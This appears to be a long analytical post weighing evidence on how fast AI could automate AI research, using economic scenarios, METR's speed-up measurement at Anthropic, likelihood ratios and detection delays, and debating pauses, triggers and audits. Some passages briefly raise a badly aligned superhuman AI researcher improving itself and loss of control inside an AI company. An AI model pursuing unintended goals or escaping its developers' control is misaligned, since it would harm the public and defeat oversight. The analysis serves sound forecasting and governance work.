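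On this measure, recent data fit a slower setting than the data from early 2026 did. By the AI Futures Project's rule, 4.4-fold growth corresponds to fewer than 10 ECI points a year, well below Epoch's trend of 14. Yet METR estimated that during the same months Anthropic's research was progressing about twice as fast as before. Both can be true because METR's evidence included models that customers couldn't yet buy, and a chip shortage can limit sales. Revenue growth can therefore fall while research speeds up, so slower revenue growth is weak evidence against a fast setting.

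### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Charles Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how AI would affect the American economy under different assumptions. Anthropic's research institute published the paper. Jones's growth equation underlies many takeoff models.

In Korinek and colleagues' model, AI's effect on output depends on the product of three numbers: the share of all work that AI can help with, the share of that work for which people actually use it, and the productivity gain when they do. In mid-2026 the first two are 14% and 10%, so people use AI for 1.4% of all work. By 2030 the first reaches 20%, 30% or 50%, and the second reaches 20%, 40% or 60%, depending on the scenario. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the three scenarios.

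| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work done with AI, start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth in 2027* | 2.2% | 3% | 6% |
| GDP growth in 2028* | 2.3% | 4% | 11% |
| GDP growth in 2029 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| GDP at start of 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers, start of 2030 | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Capital's share of income, start of 2030 | 40.6% | 43.9% | 54.8% |

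Asterisks mark rough calculations from the paper's equations. The other figures come from the paper.

Almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Growth in the dot-com boom peaked at 4.7% in 1999. Growth in the extreme scenario passes that rate in 2027, so the annual figures published in early 2028 could show this. In the substantial scenario, growth doesn't pass 4.7% until 2029, and the figures for that year would appear in early 2030.

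Employment doesn't clearly give an earlier warning in this model. Overall unemployment in 2030 is 4.6% in the substantial scenario and 3.9% in the modest one, a gap that a mild recession could produce, while GDP growth differs by three percentage points. However, statisticians publish employment data monthly and can separate the occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment data alone could also fail to show a large effect of AI, because wages may fall instead of employment. If wages adjust freely in the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers stays at 2.6%, but their wages are 42% lower than they would be without AI. If wages hardly adjust, unemployment reaches 24%.

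Even the extreme scenario leaves out rapid progress in robotics and important feedback between research and automation, which are much of what makes a takeoff fast. Korinek and colleagues say their model can't produce research-driven explosive growth, so their estimates of AI's effect through innovation are probably too low.

### Christiano's doubling test

AI Impacts quotes a definition of slow takeoff, proposed by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, that is based on world output. A takeoff is slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Output must grow 19% a year to double in four years. At the normal rate of about 3%, doubling takes 23 years.

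The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost any takeoff would count as slow, because even a little growth in the preceding three years makes output double over four years slightly before it doubles over one.

A takeoff that is slow by this definition can still be abrupt. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* considers AI that can perfectly replace people and whose output triples every year. The economy first doubles in a single year when AI goes from producing as much as people do to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI's output rises from about 1% of human output to 100%, and the economy grows by 2%, 7%, 20% and 50%, not counting ordinary growth. That almost doubles the economy, and ordinary growth supplies the rest, so the takeoff counts as slow.

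If AI's output quadruples every year instead, the first one-year doubling of the economy begins when AI produces about half as much as people. The economy has grown only 1.7-fold in the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. The classification therefore depends on whether AI's output triples or quadruples each year.

To estimate when the test could be settled, suppose AI's output in late 2026 is about 0.25% of human output, as Anthropic's revenue roughly implies, and ordinary growth is 3% a year. If AI's output triples every year, the four-year doubling ends in spring 2032, when AI produces about 80% as much as people. If it quadruples every year, the one-year doubling ends in autumn 2031, when AI produces almost twice as much as people. Observers could distinguish these growth rates much sooner by measuring AI's output directly, if they could measure it well.

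### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus argues that rapid progress in computing accelerates the whole economy only if computing can readily replace other inputs, such as labour, or if consumers readily switch to its products. Otherwise, the inputs that improve slowly come to limit growth. He derives seven tests for early signs of explosive growth and applies them to American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2014.

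| What should happen as a singularity approaches | What the data showed |
|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods whose prices fall fastest | No, it shifted slightly away from them |
| Productivity growth rises | No, it declined slightly from 1949 to 2014 |
| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, by about half a percentage point a year since 2000 |
| Capital goods become cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | No, the yearly decline slowed from 1.5% to 0.5% |
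| The stock of capital grows much faster than output | No, it grew slightly more slowly |
| Information technology and intellectual property make up more of the capital stock | Yes, but the share of computers fell after 1990 |
| Wage growth accelerates | No, it slowed from 2.0% to 1.1% a year |

Nordhaus defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. In his simulation, growth passes that rate when capital receives about 80% of income. If the trend since 2000 continued in a straight line, capital's share would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. According to *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a summary of the work, his 2021 version also implies that no singularity is near.

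The tests are sensible, but the date of 2100 deserves little weight now. It extends a trend from years when AI did almost none of the economy's work, which can't show what happens when AI does much of it. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, capital's share rises by about 4.2 points a year. If it kept rising at that rate from 2030, it would reach 80% in 2036.

Capital's share could also distinguish the scenarios before 2030. Scaling the paper's 2030 figures by the amount of work done with AI suggests a rise of about 3.5 points by the end of 2027 in the extreme scenario and about one point in the substantial one. A one-point rise would be weak evidence, because the share rose by about six points between 2000 and 2013 for reasons economists still dispute, including changes in housing and errors in measurement.

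### Slow adoption and quiet data

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a "normal technology". They argue that useful inventions spread slowly because organisations have to change how they work, and because people are cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. Factories, for example, took decades to reorganise around electric motors. On this view, AI's capabilities could improve very fast while economic output stayed near its trend for years.

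In the equations of Korinek and colleagues, slow adoption can make fast AI progress hard to see in GDP. Suppose that by 2030 AI can help with half of all work (about 80% of cognitive work), as in the extreme scenario. If people still use it for only 10% of the work it can help with, as in 2026, they use it for 5% of all work. With the modest scenario's productivity gain, GDP would then be about 2% higher than without AI, compared with 1.6% higher in the modest scenario itself.

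The model uses only the product of the two shares, so output data can't distinguish highly capable AI that is little used from less capable AI that is widely used. Economic data that show little change are therefore weak evidence against a fast setting. Korinek and colleagues say the small effects on employment so far could mean either that AI's effects will stay small or that a much larger change has only just begun.

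However, slow adoption elsewhere does not necessarily slow AI research. The companies that build the strongest models also use them, and can change how their own researchers work without customers' consent. AI's share of Anthropic's research and development had reached 26% by August 2026, whereas only 18% of American firms used AI for anything in late 2025. A software feedback loop could run for some time inside a few companies before the rest of the economy changed much.

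The companies depend partly on the wider economy because they need money for chips. If adoption stalled, Anthropic would struggle to pay an average of $108 billion a year for computing, and its research could then slow because it could run fewer experiments. Slow adoption is a bigger obstacle to a takeoff that needs many more chips than to one driven by software alone.

Fast revenue growth is only weak evidence against the normal-technology view, because the revenue may come from a small part of the economy. Anthropic has 11,900 customers that pay more than $100,000 a year, according to TMTPost's *Anthropic：截至今年10月底，年化营收约为810亿美元* (2026). The evidence would be stronger if the share of suitable work for which people use AI rose from 10% to 40% or more within a few years, especially in fields such as medicine and law, where Narayanan and Kapoor expect the most caution. AI that could take over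 a whole job without reorganisation would also count against the view, since it would remove the main cause of delay. The view would gain support if ECI scores kept rising by 14 points a year while people still used AI for only about 10% of suitable work.

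## How soon evidence could decide, and how much time it would leave

A gap larger than the measurement error doesn't by itself settle which setting is right. Statisticians express the strength of a result as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the result is under one hypothesis than under another. A ratio of 5 in favour of the fast setting turns even odds into 5 to 1, a probability of 83%, but someone who began at 4 to 1 against that setting would end up only slightly in favour of it.

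### How strongly one measurement favours the fast setting

Suppose a slow setting predicts that a company's pace of progress is now 1.2 times its earlier rate, a fast setting predicts 1.7, and the measured value is 1.9, as it was for Anthropic's benchmark index. METR's 95% interval for that figure, as Bot Mutiny gives it, runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If the errors are log-normal, meaning that the logarithm of the measured pace follows a bell curve around the logarithm of the true one, the standard deviation is

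σ = ln(2.8/1.5) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.16

The measured value is then 0.7 standard deviations from the fast prediction and 2.9 from the slow one, and the likelihood ratio is

e^((2.9² − 0.7²)/2) ≈ 50

The data favour the fast setting by about 50 to 1. But METR allowed for more kinds of error in its overall judgement, which gave a range of 1.3 to 3. Treating that range as a 90% interval raises σ to 0.25 and cuts the ratio to about 5 to 1.

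The ratio is sensitive because it depends on how often very large errors occur, which nobody knows well. The 95% interval is also lopsided, and estimating σ from its lower half alone would give a ratio above 900.

Doubts about causes and about the models matter even more, as the following rough calculations show.

| Assumption | σ = 0.16 | σ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| AI is the only cause and the measurement is sound | 50 to 1 for fast | 5 to 1 for fast |
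| 10% chance that the measurement is uninformative | 15 to 1 for fast | 4 to 1 for fast |
| Other causes multiplied the pace by 1.15 | 7 to 1 for fast | 2 to 1 for fast |
| Other causes multiplied the pace by 1.38 | 1.6 to 1 for slow | 1.2 to 1 for slow |
| The fast setting predicted 1.33 instead of 1.7 | 5 to 1 for fast | 2 to 1 for fast |

The second row assumes that an uninformative measurement could fall anywhere from 1 to 3 on a logarithmic scale, whichever setting is true.

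Both settings predict only AI's contribution, but the measurement includes every cause of the acceleration, so the next two rows adjust for other causes. A factor of 1.15 for other causes corresponds to METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. A factor of 1.38 means that AI accounts for half. At a factor of 1.33, the evidence favors neither setting, whatever the measurement error. Tadepalli's rival explanation, more computing power for experiments, could supply a factor of 1.5 if that computing power grew fourfold beyond its earlier trend. That would be enough to make the evidence favor the other setting. More precise benchmarks wouldn't help, because they can't separate AI's contribution from other causes.

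The last row corrects for hindsight. The AI Futures Project derived its figure of 1.7 from METR's measurement, so a fast setting that predicts 1.7 is bound to fit that measurement. Kokotajlo's August estimates implied a pace of about 1.33, and testing that earlier prediction gives much weaker support.

Someone who began at 4 to 1 against the fast setting could therefore end up anywhere from less than 20% to 93% confident in it, depending on the row and column. A single measurement of the pace can justify a large change of mind, but it isn't enough to settle the question.

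### How long an acceleration takes to show

The best test of detection speed is a simulation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which describes the statistical method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The researchers simulated several hundred AI models and a set of benchmarks, made the models' capabilities start improving twice as fast at a chosen date, and gave the method only the benchmark scores. The method fits two straight lines that meet at a break, and reports an acceleration if the second is steep enough compared with the first.

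With moderate noise, and with every model accelerating, the alarm came two to three months after the break. With eight times the noise, detection took about four times as long. This matches the rule that the error in a straight line's slope shrinks with the length of the record to the power of 1.5, so eight times the noise requires a record 8^(2/3), or four, times as long. By the same rule, detection takes about twice as long with a tenth as many models. An observer who follows one company, with a handful of models a year, should therefore expect to wait longer than in the simulation.

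False alarms are the larger problem. In simulations with no acceleration, the method raised an alarm 38% of the time on average, with rates from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. At the average rate, even if the method caught every real acceleration, an alarm would be only 2.6 times as likely with an acceleration as without one (a likelihood ratio of 1/0.38). Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

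On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, after which capabilities improved 1.95 times as fast. That is just below the paper's threshold of 2, so it would not have triggered an alarm. The paper appeared 20 months after the break. Epoch AI's analysis of the same period came out in April 2026, 19 months after the first reasoning models. Analysts could have looked sooner, and METR had already noticed faster growth in time horizons in 2025. But these delays show how long public confirmation can take when nobody runs the test continuously.

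Secrecy adds further delay. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and published a week later, so even a prompt audit takes about three months. Its estimate appeared 13 months after the baseline period ended. Outsiders had some warning, since Mowshowitz notes that about six weeks before his November article, the speed-up was given as 1.5 or more in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5. The delay in recognising AI's contribution was probably shorter than 13 months, because METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025.

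Six months is a reasonable working estimate, with three months to collect data and three for an audit. Staff who watch internal scores continuously might need only three months, while people who rely on public evidence might need a year.

### How much of the remaining time the delay uses up

A hypothetical example shows how much time such delays use up. Suppose the gap between a slow and a fast setting becomes visible when both worlds are three years from full automation of AI research, at the pace of progress before AI sped it up. AI has sped up progress 1.2-fold in the slow world and 1.7-fold in the fast one. The part of the speed-up above 1 then doubles every 12 months in the slow world and every 3.3 months in the fast one. The fast world's rate is the one implied by a rise from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November.

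| | Slow setting | Fast setting |
|---|---|---|
| Time until full automation | 25 months | 10 months |
| Time left after a 3-month delay | 22 months | 7 months |
| Time left after a 6-month delay | 19 months | 4 months |
| Time left after a 13-month delay | 12 months | None |

The fast setting leaves less time because full automation is closer and AI improves more while observers wait. In six months, AI makes as much progress as it would have made at the old pace in about seven months in the slow setting and 14 months in the fast one.

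The simulations in earlier sections show the same pattern. The next table gives the time between the visible gap and the milestone, minus a six-month delay. The Automated Coder (AC) comes before full automation of research, so the rows aren't strictly comparable.

| Comparison | Gap becomes visible | Milestone | Time left, faster setting | Time left, slower setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, central and conservative | End of 2027 | All AI research tasks | Less than 6 months | 7 to 8 years |
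| METR's simpler model, fast and slow automation | October 2026 | 99% of AI research tasks | Almost 2 years | About 11 years |
| Uplift minus one doubles every 3.5 or 5 months | May 2027 | AC | None | 6 months |
| Time-horizon doublings get easier or stay equally hard | May 2028 | AC, if it needs a horizon of one working year | None | None |

METR's simpler model leaves the most time, but only if someone can measure the automation fraction to within 20 percentage points. The forecasts made after METR's assessment leave less time. The AI Futures Project's filtered model put the median date of the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) three months after the assessment appeared, and the project's simpler methods gave 8 to 20 months. Cotra's naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, puts superintelligence within a year.

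Evidence about what follows full automation comes later still. Observers can't tell from the pace of progress how much improvements in AI add to research effort until AI does most of the research, and by then full automation is near. In the earlier example of a fast takeoff, the first doubling of uplift takes four months and ten doublings take 13 months. The simplest test of acceleration is to compare two complete doublings, which isn't possible until almost seven months have passed. That is more than half of the 13 months, even with no delay in reporting.

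### What the forecasters expected to learn

In December 2025, Kokotajlo expected little evidence about takeoff speed to emerge in 2026. He was largely right about the period after full automation, since forecasters were still unsure after the new evidence whether progress would accelerate then. But strong evidence emerged about the earlier stage, when AI speeds up research that people still direct, and forecasters sharply revised their forecasts for full automation in response.

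Around the same time, a reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether a year of data would reduce the uncertainty about when AC would arrive. Lifland replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty "could easily go up". The forecasters would probably become slightly more confident if AC looked closer or no further away, but they might become less confident if it looked more distant, because growth in chips and staff slows in later years and the possible dates spread out.

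Part of this effect is arithmetic. Suppose a forecaster's plausible range always runs from half the median waiting time to twice the median. If the median falls from four years to one, the range shrinks from six years wide (two to eight years) to a year and a half (six months to two years), even though the forecaster is just as uncertain relative to the median.

The forecasts followed the pattern Lifland described, moving earlier and closer together. In August the forecasters' medians for AC were more than two years apart, and by November they all thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027. But their confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In August, when their dates had barely changed, Lifland and colleagues felt "somewhat more confident" because their methods had improved. Less than three months later, METR's measurement surprised them. They became less uncertain about the dates but had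 new reasons to doubt the model that produced them.

Individual indicators also swung widely. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, the AI Futures Project's grading in early 2026 put uplift at 17% of what the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. By November, the project's forecasters calculated that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. Uplift probably grew quickly in between, but the two figures are based on different kinds of evidence, so some of the change may come from how it was measured.

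A related difficulty is that the time-horizon test lost precision in early 2026, just as progress seemed to be speeding up. In January, Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 60% chance of it falling between 15 and 40 hours. By March, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already felt much too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, up from about five for the model before it. But the interval around that estimate was wide enough to include both almost no improvement and a value far beyond her forecast for December.

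### Acting before proof

Three responses seem reasonable when the evidence may come too late: slowing AI development now, waiting while making society more resilient, or agreeing in advance on the measurements that would trigger a slowdown.

Lifland and colleagues want companies to pause or substantially slow frontier development now, ideally through an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. They think companies are not on track to make a SAR that reliably pursues the goals its developers intend, and that using a badly aligned SAR to improve itself would be extremely dangerous. They also expect China could probably steal the method for training a SAR, and perhaps the model itself.

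The best argument for acting early is that, in the fast setting, proof may come too late to act on. If a needless pause does 1 unit of harm and an unprepared takeoff does 20, a pause that reliably prevents the larger harm is worthwhile once the probability of a fast takeoff exceeds about 5%. Most of the likelihood ratios above would put even a fairly sceptical observer's probability well above that.

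The argument depends on the size of the two losses and on whether a pause would work, and people disagree about all three. A pause also delays medical and scientific benefits, and one company that pauses alone may lose its lead. A pause could even make takeoff faster if chip production continued, because companies would have more computing power by the time it ended. An agreement that covered chips as well as training would avoid this, but it would be harder to negotiate.

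Advocates of waiting point to obstacles that could still slow progress. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) argues that faster coding doesn't remove the need for computing clusters, electricity and clean data to test ideas, and that it shifts the pressure to hardware and checking. This explains well why a tenfold uplift might only double the pace, but it is a weaker reason to expect the pace to stop rising, because the progress METR measured already reflects those obstacles. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck for the coming year.

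The acceleration may also be temporary. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Waiting until late 2027 would test this explanation, but by then SAR would already have arrived according to most of the AI Futures Project's methods.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, favour resilience, meaning measures that help under many possible futures. Better computer security and stronger defences against misuse are useful whether takeoff is slow or fast, and they are still worth having if an alarm proves false. The main objection is that they take years to build, and a fast takeoff may not leave enough time. They also do little about a loss of control inside an AI company. Resilience is therefore worth starting on now, but it doesn't justify postponing a decision about the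 pace of development.

A trigger fixed in advance, such as Anthropic's twofold threshold, lets people agree on a response before they know whom it will burden. It also doesn't restrict development if the fast setting turns out to be wrong. However, the trigger has to be set lower to allow for the time it takes to recognise that it has been reached. If the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles every 3.3 months and recognition takes four months, a company that wants to respond before the speed-up reaches 2 must set the trigger at 1.43. If recognition takes six months, the trigger has to be 1.28.

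Such low triggers would often go off by mistake. In a slow world where the true pace is 1.2, about one measurement in seven would exceed 1.43 with the smaller error used above, and one in four with the larger. A sensible design would attach a minor response to the low trigger, such as an immediate outside audit, and reserve a pause for stronger evidence. Even this requires someone other than the company to decide whether a trigger has been reached, because the definition of the baseline alone can change whether the measured pace is above or below 2.

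### What could bring the evidence forward

Bottleneck experiments could provide the earliest evidence about the period after full automation. In the trial described earlier, a company would multiply AI labour while holding chips fixed. With ten times the labour, the predictions for a fairly strong bottleneck (ρ = −0.4) and a mild one (ρ = 0) are so close that a clear result would favour one by less than 2 to 1, assuming σ is 0.25. With a hundred times the labour, it would favour one by about 900 to 1. The chance of a flawed experiment would lower that figure considerably, but the result would still be stronger evidence than anything now public. It would apply only to the kinds of research today's AI agents can do.

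Repeated uplift trials would help with the earlier stage, if they avoided the problems that made METR's latest one unreliable. A trial could compare the newest model with one from the previous year, since people might accept using an older model more readily than working without AI. It could also count the work finished in a week instead of timing single tasks. Trials run every few months would measure how fast uplift is growing, which distinguishes the settings.

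Regular audits would remove much of the delay of starting each investigation from scratch. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) set out a plan for periodic assessments of whole AI companies instead of individual models. METR would combine these into public assessments of the industry. Comparing companies would also help identify what caused an acceleration. If computing power for experiments grew equally fast at two companies, but research sped up only at the one that had delegated more of it to AI, AI would be the more likely cause.

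The most useful internal figures to disclose are probably those that distinguish causes. The likelihood ratios above changed far more with the size of the other causes than with a plausible chance that a measurement was uninformative, so disclosing a company's yearly computing power for experiments could be more useful than another benchmark score. The dates when staff first used each internal model would also help, because outsiders could then measure the pace without waiting for public releases.

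Anthropic justified its redactions to METR by saying the details could speed up other developers. This is a serious objection to publishing everything, since a disclosure that helped competitors would shorten the time it was supposed to save. It is a weaker objection to showing the evidence to a government in confidence. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Officials would then have the evidence METR found most informative, but METR and Anthropic's own researchers have already seen it and remain unsure how to interpret it.
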